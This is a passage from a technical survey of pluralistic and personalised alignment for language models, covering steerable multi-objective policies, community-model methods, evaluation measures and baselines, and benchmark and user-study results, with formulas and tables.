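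They report a better trade-off curve than either rewarded soups or direct training on blended rewards, using about 10% of the computing time of direct training. The developer stores one ordinary model, which users with different settings can share. The weakness is that the model's replies may not reach the requested scores. With equal weights, the model is asked for the maximum on both scores, which no reply can achieve for some questions.

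### Training one policy over many settings

Conditional language policy, which Wang, Kidambi and colleagues introduced in 2024, brings the weights into reinforcement learning. Each training step draws a set of weights, gives them to the policy, and scores its responses by those same weights:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,\lambda)}\big[\textstyle\sum_i\lambda_i\,r_i(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,\lambda)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

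The policy can receive the weights as text in the prompt or through a learned combination of parameters. Unlike the soups, it is trained on blends of the preferences. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, by Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, uses a similar method. It also puts the weights in the prompt, and it trains with a form of DPO that uses new responses generated by the policy during training.

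A model can largely ignore numbers in a prompt, however. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, act on the model's parameters instead. Their method, LambdaMix, keeps the base model's weights $W_0$ fixed and adds one adapter per reward:

$$W(\lambda)=W_0+c\,\sum_i\lambda_i\,B_iA_i$$

where $c$ is a fixed scale. This looks like a soup, but the adapters train together. One training step goes like this:

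1. Choose weights, starting at 50/50 and moving towards the extremes as training goes on.
2. Mix the adapters in those proportions and write eight responses to each prompt.
3. Score every response on both rewards, and express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average of the eight.
4. Combine the two numbers using the same weights, and update both adapters to favour the responses with the highest totals.

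With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a response one standard deviation above average on the first reward and one below on the second gets a combined score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Because this score is positive, training makes the response more likely.

Karouzos and Aletras tested this on four models, using one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B over eleven settings. Hypervolume here is the area that the settings cover on the plot of the two scores, so larger is better. Each range is the difference between the highest and lowest average values of a score.

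| Version | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| LambdaMix, only the adapter mix varied in training | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| LambdaMix, only the reward weights varied | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| LambdaMix, neither varied | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The ranges are the strongest evidence for the method, because varying the mix and the reward weights together moves the scores more than ten times as far as varying either alone. Hypervolume is less informative about steering. The version trained only at 50/50 hardly responds to its setting, yet it has a larger hypervolume than the policy with weights in its prompt. LambdaMix's middle setting alone would have a hypervolume of 0.787, so some of LambdaMix's lead comes from being a better model overall, perhaps because it has twice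 as many trainable parameters.

For this model, the storage and training costs were as follows. A completion is one response written during training.

| Method | Training runs | Completions | Stored parameters | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | Any |
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Averaging two specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
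| Five specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

Averaging two specialist models gave a smaller hypervolume than putting the preference weights in the prompt. LambdaMix also did well on mathematics problems with formatting rules. On the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, raising the weight on correctness from 0 to 1 increased accuracy from 47% to 95% and reduced compliance with the rules from 98% to 75%. Accuracy rose and compliance fell at every step.

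On Olmo 3 7B, a system that routes between separately trained adapters had a larger hypervolume than LambdaMix in both tests. In a third test, on rewriting comments to hide personal details, the standardisation in step 3 reduced LambdaMix's hypervolume on both models, leaving it below the routing system's on Qwen3.5-9B. All the scores came from reward models or automatic checks, and every test had only two rewards.

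### Modular Pluralism and its community models

Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the main model alone and gives it advisers. These are smaller language models, each fine-tuned on text from one community, such as readers of left-leaning or right-leaning news. They comment on the user's question, and the main model uses their comments differently for each of the three pluralism targets:

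- For **Overton pluralism**, it summarises all the comments in one reply. On car-free streets, the reply would cover broad expansion, exemptions and keeping current access, provided that some community model raised each of them.
- For **steerable pluralism**, it picks the comment that best fits the perspective the user asked for, and answers in light of that comment.
- For **distributional pluralism**, it works out the probability of each answer once for every community's comment, then averages the results.

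Wu and Bodhwani write this kind of average as

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_k \alpha_k\,P_k(y\mid x)$$

where $P_k$ is the distribution of answers for community $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. Suppose three communities make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a city, and their members support broad expansion with probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted average is 51%. With equal weights it is 40%. If the developer then splits the first community into two models with the same views, the equally weighted average rises to 50%, though nobody in the city has changed their mind. Population shares avoid this, but only if the communities divide up the population without overlapping.

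A developer can add a community by training one more small model, and doesn't need access to the main model's weights. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that no weighting of the community models can restore a view that none of them expresses. The main model also writes the final text, so it may soften or distort what a community model supplied.

### Spectrum Tuning

The methods described so far need a fixed list of rewards or communities. Spectrum Tuning, from Sorensen and colleagues in 2025, instead trains a model to infer a new target from its prompt. The training data cover more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, from individuals' ratings to lists of random numbers. Each prompt describes a source of answers and shows some examples, and the model learns to predict further answers from that source.

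Training uses the ordinary loss for predicting text, which is an advantage here. If 70% of the answers to a question are "yes", this loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, so training doesn't exaggerate the majority the way RLHF does.

Sorensen and colleagues found that standard post-training helps a model use what it knows but makes it worse at following examples that contradict its expectations. Spectrum Tuning often made models more steerable, and better at covering the range of valid answers, than either the original pretrained models or their instruction-tuned versions. It gives the user no numerical weights to set, so someone has to steer the model with a description or examples, and a misleading description will produce a misleading profile.

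### Weights on qualities and weights on groups

Most experiments on steerable policies use qualities that a designer chose, such as helpfulness or brevity. The mathematics is the same if $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of two groups of people, but a 70/30 blend is then a compromise between the groups rather than one possible taste, as a 70/30 blend of detail and brevity would be. This compromise brings all the problems of comparing reward scales across groups.

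A 70/30 blend also doesn't express one group's view in 70% of replies. If A and C in the first example were the favourite answers of two groups, the blended policy would mostly produce B. A developer who wants to match the groups' shares can instead draw a profile at random for each conversation, as with a calibrated set of reward functions.

One policy could serve all groups if they differed mainly in how they weigh a few qualities. *LoRe* provides some indirect evidence that they do. Its low-rank reward models, which give each person weights on a few base scores, predicted new people's choices better than a single reward did. But the base scores came from people's choices rather than a designer's list, and the weights belonged to individuals, not groups. The human judges of the personalized soups applied preferences that the researchers had assigned, so their votes don't show what the judges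 themselves wanted.

Rame and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums can't capture every kind of preference. Someone may want a short answer unless the question is medical, or reject any reply that insults their religion, however helpful it is. Before presenting a brevity setting as a group's profile, a developer should fit the weights to comparisons by some of the group's members and check how well those weights predict other members' choices. If a reward model trained on the group's own comparisons predicts those choices much better, the list of qualities is missing something.

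### Who chooses the setting

The user can choose the preferences directly. Jang and colleagues favour this because it lets people decide which preferences to state and how much personal information to reveal. This works well for qualities that people can name, such as length or reading level. Numbers are harder to choose, since few people know whether they want 0.6 or 0.7 on helpfulness. Rame and colleagues suggest trying a range of blends on sample questions and keeping the one that does best by the user's own standard.

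**An inferred profile** can steer a policy without the user having to specify their preferences. The vectors that earlier methods infer from a person's comparisons can condition a policy as well as a reward model. In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024), a small network takes a few of a person's comparisons and outputs multipliers that adjust the language model's parameters for that person.

The system can infer a user's weights wrongly, and some errors matter more than others. Suppose a user's true weights are 0.3 on detail and 0.7 on brevity. If the system infers 0.7 and 0.3, it still mostly writes B, the user's best option, which is worth 3.0 to them. If it infers 0.9 and 0.1, it writes A, which is worth only 1.2. When the system is unsure, it should use the average of the plausible weights, because a reply's value is a weighted sum and its expected value therefore equals its value at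 the average weights. If 0.9 and 0.3 are equally likely for detail, the right setting is 0.6, which again favours B. A person's weights remain very uncertain after a handful of comparisons, so a cautious system would stay near the middle for some time.

Inferring a user's profile from how they write or where they live risks the same stereotyping that group labels cause. Users should at least be able to see and change the setting. This matters more for opinions than for style, because a user may not notice that the model's answers are based on a guess about their politics.

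**The developer** can also fix the setting for a product, such as concise replies in a customer-service tool. This is the easiest case to test. The developer still makes the choice, as it would when training a compromise policy.

### Limits that hold at every setting

Users can ask for harmful profiles as easily as harmless ones. Karouzos and Aletras warn that anyone who controls the weights can turn harmlessness down, and they recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where necessary. Rame and colleagues also worry that some profiles could reinforce people's biases and narrow the information they see. They endorse "personalization within bounds", an idea from earlier work, and suggest that models trained on carefully inspected rewards could set those bounds.

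The simplest restriction is to require a minimum weight for harmlessness, but this doesn't rule out dangerous replies. Suppose the minimum is 0.3, a refusal scores zero on both rewards, and a dangerous reply scores 5 for helpfulness and −10 for harmlessness. At the minimum weight, the dangerous reply's combined score is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5, which is higher than the refusal's. A higher minimum would block this reply, but an equally dangerous reply that was helpful enough would still score higher than the refusal.

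A firm limit has to be enforced separately from the weighted sum of rewards. A developer can train the policy to maximise the blended reward only among replies that pass a safety requirement, and apply the same requirement at every setting. They can also check each reply separately, without using the user's profile. In LambdaMix, a harmlessness weight of zero removes the harmlessness adapter, so any protection that must always apply belongs in the fixed base model or a component that users can't switch off. The other adapter could still weaken that protection.

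Two safe endpoints don't guarantee that every blend between them is safe, so the developer has to test the settings in between. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 settings for two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Averages over many prompts can also hide individual failures. When Karouzos and Aletras tested a question about manipulation techniques in marketing, the middle setting gave the most harmful of three replies. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined and offered ethical strategies instead, and the reply scored 10.6 for harmlessness. The score was 5.8 at 50/50 and 7.8 with no weight on harmlessness.

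## Testing whether the groups are represented

A good overall score doesn't show that a model represents the groups it was meant to serve, because errors for one group can cancel out errors for another. Someone who has to judge a finished model can proceed as follows:

1. State what the model should do when people disagree, and whose judgements set the standard.
2. Choose a measure that fits this aim, and calculate it for each group separately.
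3. Test on questions, people or groups that played no part in training.
4. Run simpler alternatives on the same test data.
5. Test the replies that users will read as well as the reward model.
6. Compare safety and general ability before and after training.

### A measure for each aim

| Aim | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a person's or group's choices | Accuracy on their comparisons | Whether the model writes what they want |
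| Give a group's most common answer | Share of questions on which the model agrees with it | Members who disagree |
| Match how often people give each answer | Total variation distance | A rare answer that has vanished |
| Present the range of views | Coverage and validity | How many people hold each view |

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match:

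$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac12\sum_a |P(a)-Q(a)|$$

For a range of views, let $H$ be the set of views that people support and $M$ the set that the model presents. Wu and Bodhwani recommend two measures together:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M\cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|}$$

Suppose residents hold three views on car-free streets, and a reply presents four positions, two of which match. Coverage is 67% and validity is 50%. A reply listing ten positions could reach 100% coverage, but its validity would then be only 30%.

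The result depends on who drew up $H$. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as reasonable if most of the population would agree with it, while Sorensen and colleagues also accept answers with sizeable minority support. The stricter rule could exclude from $H$ the view of the 20% of residents who want to keep current access, and a reply that ignored this view would still get the maximum coverage score.

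### How a good score can hide a bad model

Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size. In the first group, 80% of people choose answer A, and in the second, 20% do. A model reverses these rates, choosing A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second. Both the population and the model choose A half the time overall, so the total variation distance between their overall answer distributions is zero. Within each group, the distance is 0.6.

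Their other example is a single group whose members choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. If a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, but the model omits an answer that one person in ten gives. A prediction of 60%, 30% and 10% has the same distance and keeps all three answers. A tester should therefore also list the answers that people give and the model never does. The tester needs enough samples to do this, because a model that gives an answer 10% of the time has a 12% chance of never giving it in 20 attempts.

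Small distances can also hide a change in how far apart the groups are. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another choose answer A. A model that predicts 50% for both is off by 10 percentage points for each group, and so is a model that predicts 70% and 30%. But the first model removes the difference between the groups, and the second doubles it.

The test for a steerable model is whether naming a group moves the model's answers towards that group's real answers. Wu and Bodhwani measure the distance between the two sets of answers before and after steering, then subtract the second distance from the first. If 80% of a group choose A, and naming the group raises the model's rate from 50% to 70%, the improvement is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If the rate falls to 30% instead, the change is just as large, but the result is −0.2. A rise to 99% still counts as an improvement of 0.11, although the model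 now rarely gives the answers chosen by a fifth of the group, so this measure also needs the check for missing answers.

Test results also depend on how the tester obtains the model's answers, because the probabilities a model assigns to listed options, the answers it gives when sampled repeatedly, and the percentages it states when asked can all differ. The belief markers produced by Yao and colleagues' models closely matched survey shares, but the replies often expressed a different belief than the marker did.

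The human figures are also estimates. If 80% of 50 respondents choose A, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a smaller difference between two models' errors may be due to chance.

### What to keep out of training

Testing the model on new questions from people in the training data shows whether their preferences carry over to other topics. Testing it on new people shows whether a group label, or a few answers from each person, is enough to serve them. Leaving a whole group out of training shows how well the model serves a group that supplied no data. Success on one of these tests doesn't imply success on another. A model that handles age and gender separately may still fail for older women.

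In the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, demographic details were almost useless for predicting the labels of new annotators, even though the same texts could appear in both the training and test data. A stricter test would use only annotators and texts that were absent from the training data.

If new people answer some questions first, the tester should report how many and score the model only on their other answers. With survey data, the tester should also check that seemingly new questions were not in the training data, because different datasets can draw on the same polls.

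### Baselines that expose false gains

The most important baseline for a group-specific model is one shared model trained on the same people's preference data. Comparing the group-specific model with the original model mixes the effect of training for a specific group with the effect of training on any human preferences, which may itself help.

**A persona prompt** is the alternative that takes the least work, but it needs to be compared with a prompt without the persona. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a language model given a written persona of the user chose the text it judged best from 64 candidates. It achieved only 1% to 2% of the possible improvement over a random pick, and a model judging without the persona did no worse.

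**Shuffling the group labels** tests whether the real groups matter. The tester assigns annotators to random groups of the same sizes and repeats the training. This keeps the extra parameters but removes the link to the real groups. In Orlikowski and colleagues' 2023 study of toxicity ratings, the score for women was 62.3 out of 100 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. For men, the scores were 67.7 and 67.6.

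**Questions on which the groups agree** catch invented differences, because naming a group should hardly change the model's answers to them.

How the tester averages the results can change which model looks best. Suppose a model's accuracy is 75% for a group that supplies 90% of the test comparisons and 45% for a group that supplies the other 10%. Its accuracy is 72% over all comparisons but 60% if the groups count equally. The tester should report the lowest group accuracy, here 45%, alongside either average.

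### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods for modelling individual users, using Llama 2 7B or features from it where the method allowed. They first measured how much the users in each dataset disagreed.

| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% oppose the majority | Each user's agreement with the majority |
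|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic users with opposed tastes | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit summaries, five real annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Eight reward models acting as users | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

A single reward model with a learned vector for each user performed best on all three. Separate reward models for each user came second, up to 6% behind. Where users strongly disagreed, the methods differed by up to 36%. On the summaries, nearly all the methods performed about equally well, so a developer can use figures like those in the table to predict whether personalisation is worth trying.

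The ranking of the methods changed when the researchers looked at particular users. One of the eight simulated users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared reward model failed for this user, separate models worked well, and the method with the best average only partly succeeded. For new users, Group Preference Optimization needed 30 to 300 comparisons to come close to separate models trained on 100,000. But on the dataset with opposed tastes, it failed to learn the users' preferences, and more data didn't help.

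Personalisation could also make a reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was already good at recognising safe and well-reasoned replies, and trained it further on individual users' choices. Its scores for safety and reasoning fell substantially, by up to 20%, after training on the two synthetic datasets, but hardly changed after training on the summaries. Although the test covers reward models, not chatbots trained on them, it is a good reason to repeat safety tests for every group or setting.

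### Newer comparisons on real judgements

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) compared methods on PRISM and the Reddit summaries, repeating each test with 20 random divisions of the annotators. The table shows accuracy for people whose choices were not in the training data. The tests on the Reddit summaries used the same amounts of data per annotator as Bose and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | PRISM | Summaries, 100 per annotator | Summaries, 150 per annotator |
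|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Written personas, fine-tuned | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Meta reward modelling | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

Most of the personalised methods scored within a point of the single reward, and results typically varied by about a point between divisions of the data. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe led by 10 points on PRISM, but in these results it is 1.1 points behind.

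Meta reward modelling is the paper's own method. Like LoRe, it gives each person weights on shared base scores, but it also learns starting weights that adapt well after one training step on a few answers. Training emphasises people whose choices the method predicts badly. Its figures in the table use features from a newer reward model. With the older features that most of its competitors used, it reached 64.9% on PRISM, only 0.7 points above the single reward.

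The paper also reports accuracy for the worst-served tenth of people. On PRISM, the earlier methods did worse than chance for this group. Sampling noise could explain such low scores, because each person had only about three test conversations. If a method's true accuracy were 64% for everyone and each person made three independent test choices, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 18%. A fairer test would identify the worst-served people with one set of choices and measure accuracy on another.

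Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, also found no advantage for personalisation on PRISM. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, a single reward predicted 77.9% of choices. The best personalised method, Shenfeld and colleagues' reward factorization, reached 74.3%, and LoRe reached 66.0%. The splits and models differ from those in the table, so these percentages aren't comparable with the table's.

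A second version of the single reward, which averaged scores over all the words in a reply, reached 62.1%. This choice made a difference of 16 points, enough to turn the best method into one of the worst. A large gain over a single reward may therefore only mean that the researchers compared their method with a poor version of it.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personal preferences, gives similar results. It contains 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these wishes and one that avoided them, and human annotators checked both. Gemini 3 Flash was also the best judge, with 72% to 76% accuracy depending on the topic, although it may have had an advantage in judging its own writing. Variational preference learning reached 58% to 67%, and PAL was close to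 chance.

Several general reward models, which had no information about the user, did better than these methods. One reason is that the rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general, scoring 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones. The benchmark also has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods that normally learn from several.

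### Accurate rewards and the replies they produce

A reward model that predicts people's choices well may not lead to better replies. Rezk and colleagues tested this with reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged and uses the reward to help choose each token. They measured whether the combined score from the two models still ranked a person's preferred reply higher.

On Reddit summaries, LoRe's accuracy fell only from 83% to 81%, while the accuracy of a method with a small separate network for each user fell from 77% to between 50% and 55%. Overall, the two rankings of methods were only weakly correlated, at 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings.

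They also asked models to write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared the results with the researchers' own titles. Methods whose reward accuracy differed by 20 points produced almost equally good titles. With a 7-billion-parameter model, putting relevant examples of the person's earlier preferences in the prompt worked better than any personalised reward, by about 3 points on a measure of word overlap. Dong and colleagues had found a similar use of examples to be about as accurate as guessing, but they used an older model and asked it to judge replies rather than write them.

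Reward-guided decoding is a hard test because the reward model has to score unfinished text, so the results don't show that training a policy on the same rewards would fail. But accuracy doesn't fully predict how well that training would work either, since it measures only which reply scores higher, not by how much. A reward model that scores two replies 2.00 and 2.01 is as accurate as one that scores them 2 and 4, but gives the policy much less to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can make a policy improve arbitrarily slowly for this reason. An earlier empirical study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), found only a weak positive relationship between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy.

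### A blind test with the people who supplied the data

Much of the evidence on trained policies comes from simulations. Chakraborty and colleagues' max-min policies and Chidambaram and colleagues' policies for hidden groups were both trained with simulated annotators, and language models often judge the results. The trained models are usually small, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Shetty and colleagues criticise one prompting method because it was tested on only four demographic groups without strong baselines, and another because a potentially biased language model scored its coverage of values.

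Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much stronger test in *PRISM-X*. After two years, they invited back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned a vector for each participant from their earlier ratings, another was trained with ordinary DPO on everyone's ratings together, and a third was prompted. All four were based on Llama 3.1 8B, except that some participants had a 70B version of the prompted model.

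| Model | Chosen as best opening reply | Rating compared with the original model, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a vector for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Personal details in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on pooled preferences. Learning about the individual added only 1.5 points. When participants ranked the two trained models after a full conversation, the difference between them was not statistically clear. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already adapt to people through the topics they raise.

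Length explains part of the results. The trained models' opening replies averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model and 262 for the prompted one, and people tended to prefer longer replies. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised model still had a clear advantage over the original, but the pooled model's was much smaller. Both trained models were also more flattering and more likely to act like a friend. The averages don't show whether any group was served badly. Everyone in the test had supplied training data, so the result may not apply to new users.

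The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants ranked the four models in nearly the same order as the real participants did, but they predicted individual preferences poorly. GPT-4o picked a person's favourite model 40% of the time after reading that person's conversations, and 32% of the time after holding its own. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Although the models were shown in random order, GPT-4o ranked the first one best 45% of the time and the last one best 7% of the time.

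When given the real conversations, GPT-4o ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, reversing the small difference that the experiment was designed to detect. So simulated users can help a developer discard a clearly bad model, but not decide whether personalisation is worthwhile.

People are not perfectly consistent either. Participants' ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the favourite only 69% of the time. No model can perfectly predict unstable choices, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before personalising to them. Repeating some questions, as Saravanan and colleagues propose, would show how much predictions could still improve.

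### How released systems adapt to users

According to Kirk and colleagues, released chatbots mainly personalise through the prompt. Users write custom instructions, or a memory system retrieves and summarises their earlier conversations, and the model receives this text with the question. This adapts replies to one person without separate training for each person or group.

A group-trained model therefore has to be compared with the strongest available model given a well-designed prompt. The blind test didn't do this, because it used simple prompts and models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better in the most capable models.

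The participants also found methods that rely on stated preferences or ratings more acceptable than methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits. The average acceptability scores were 74 and 53 out of 100, respectively.
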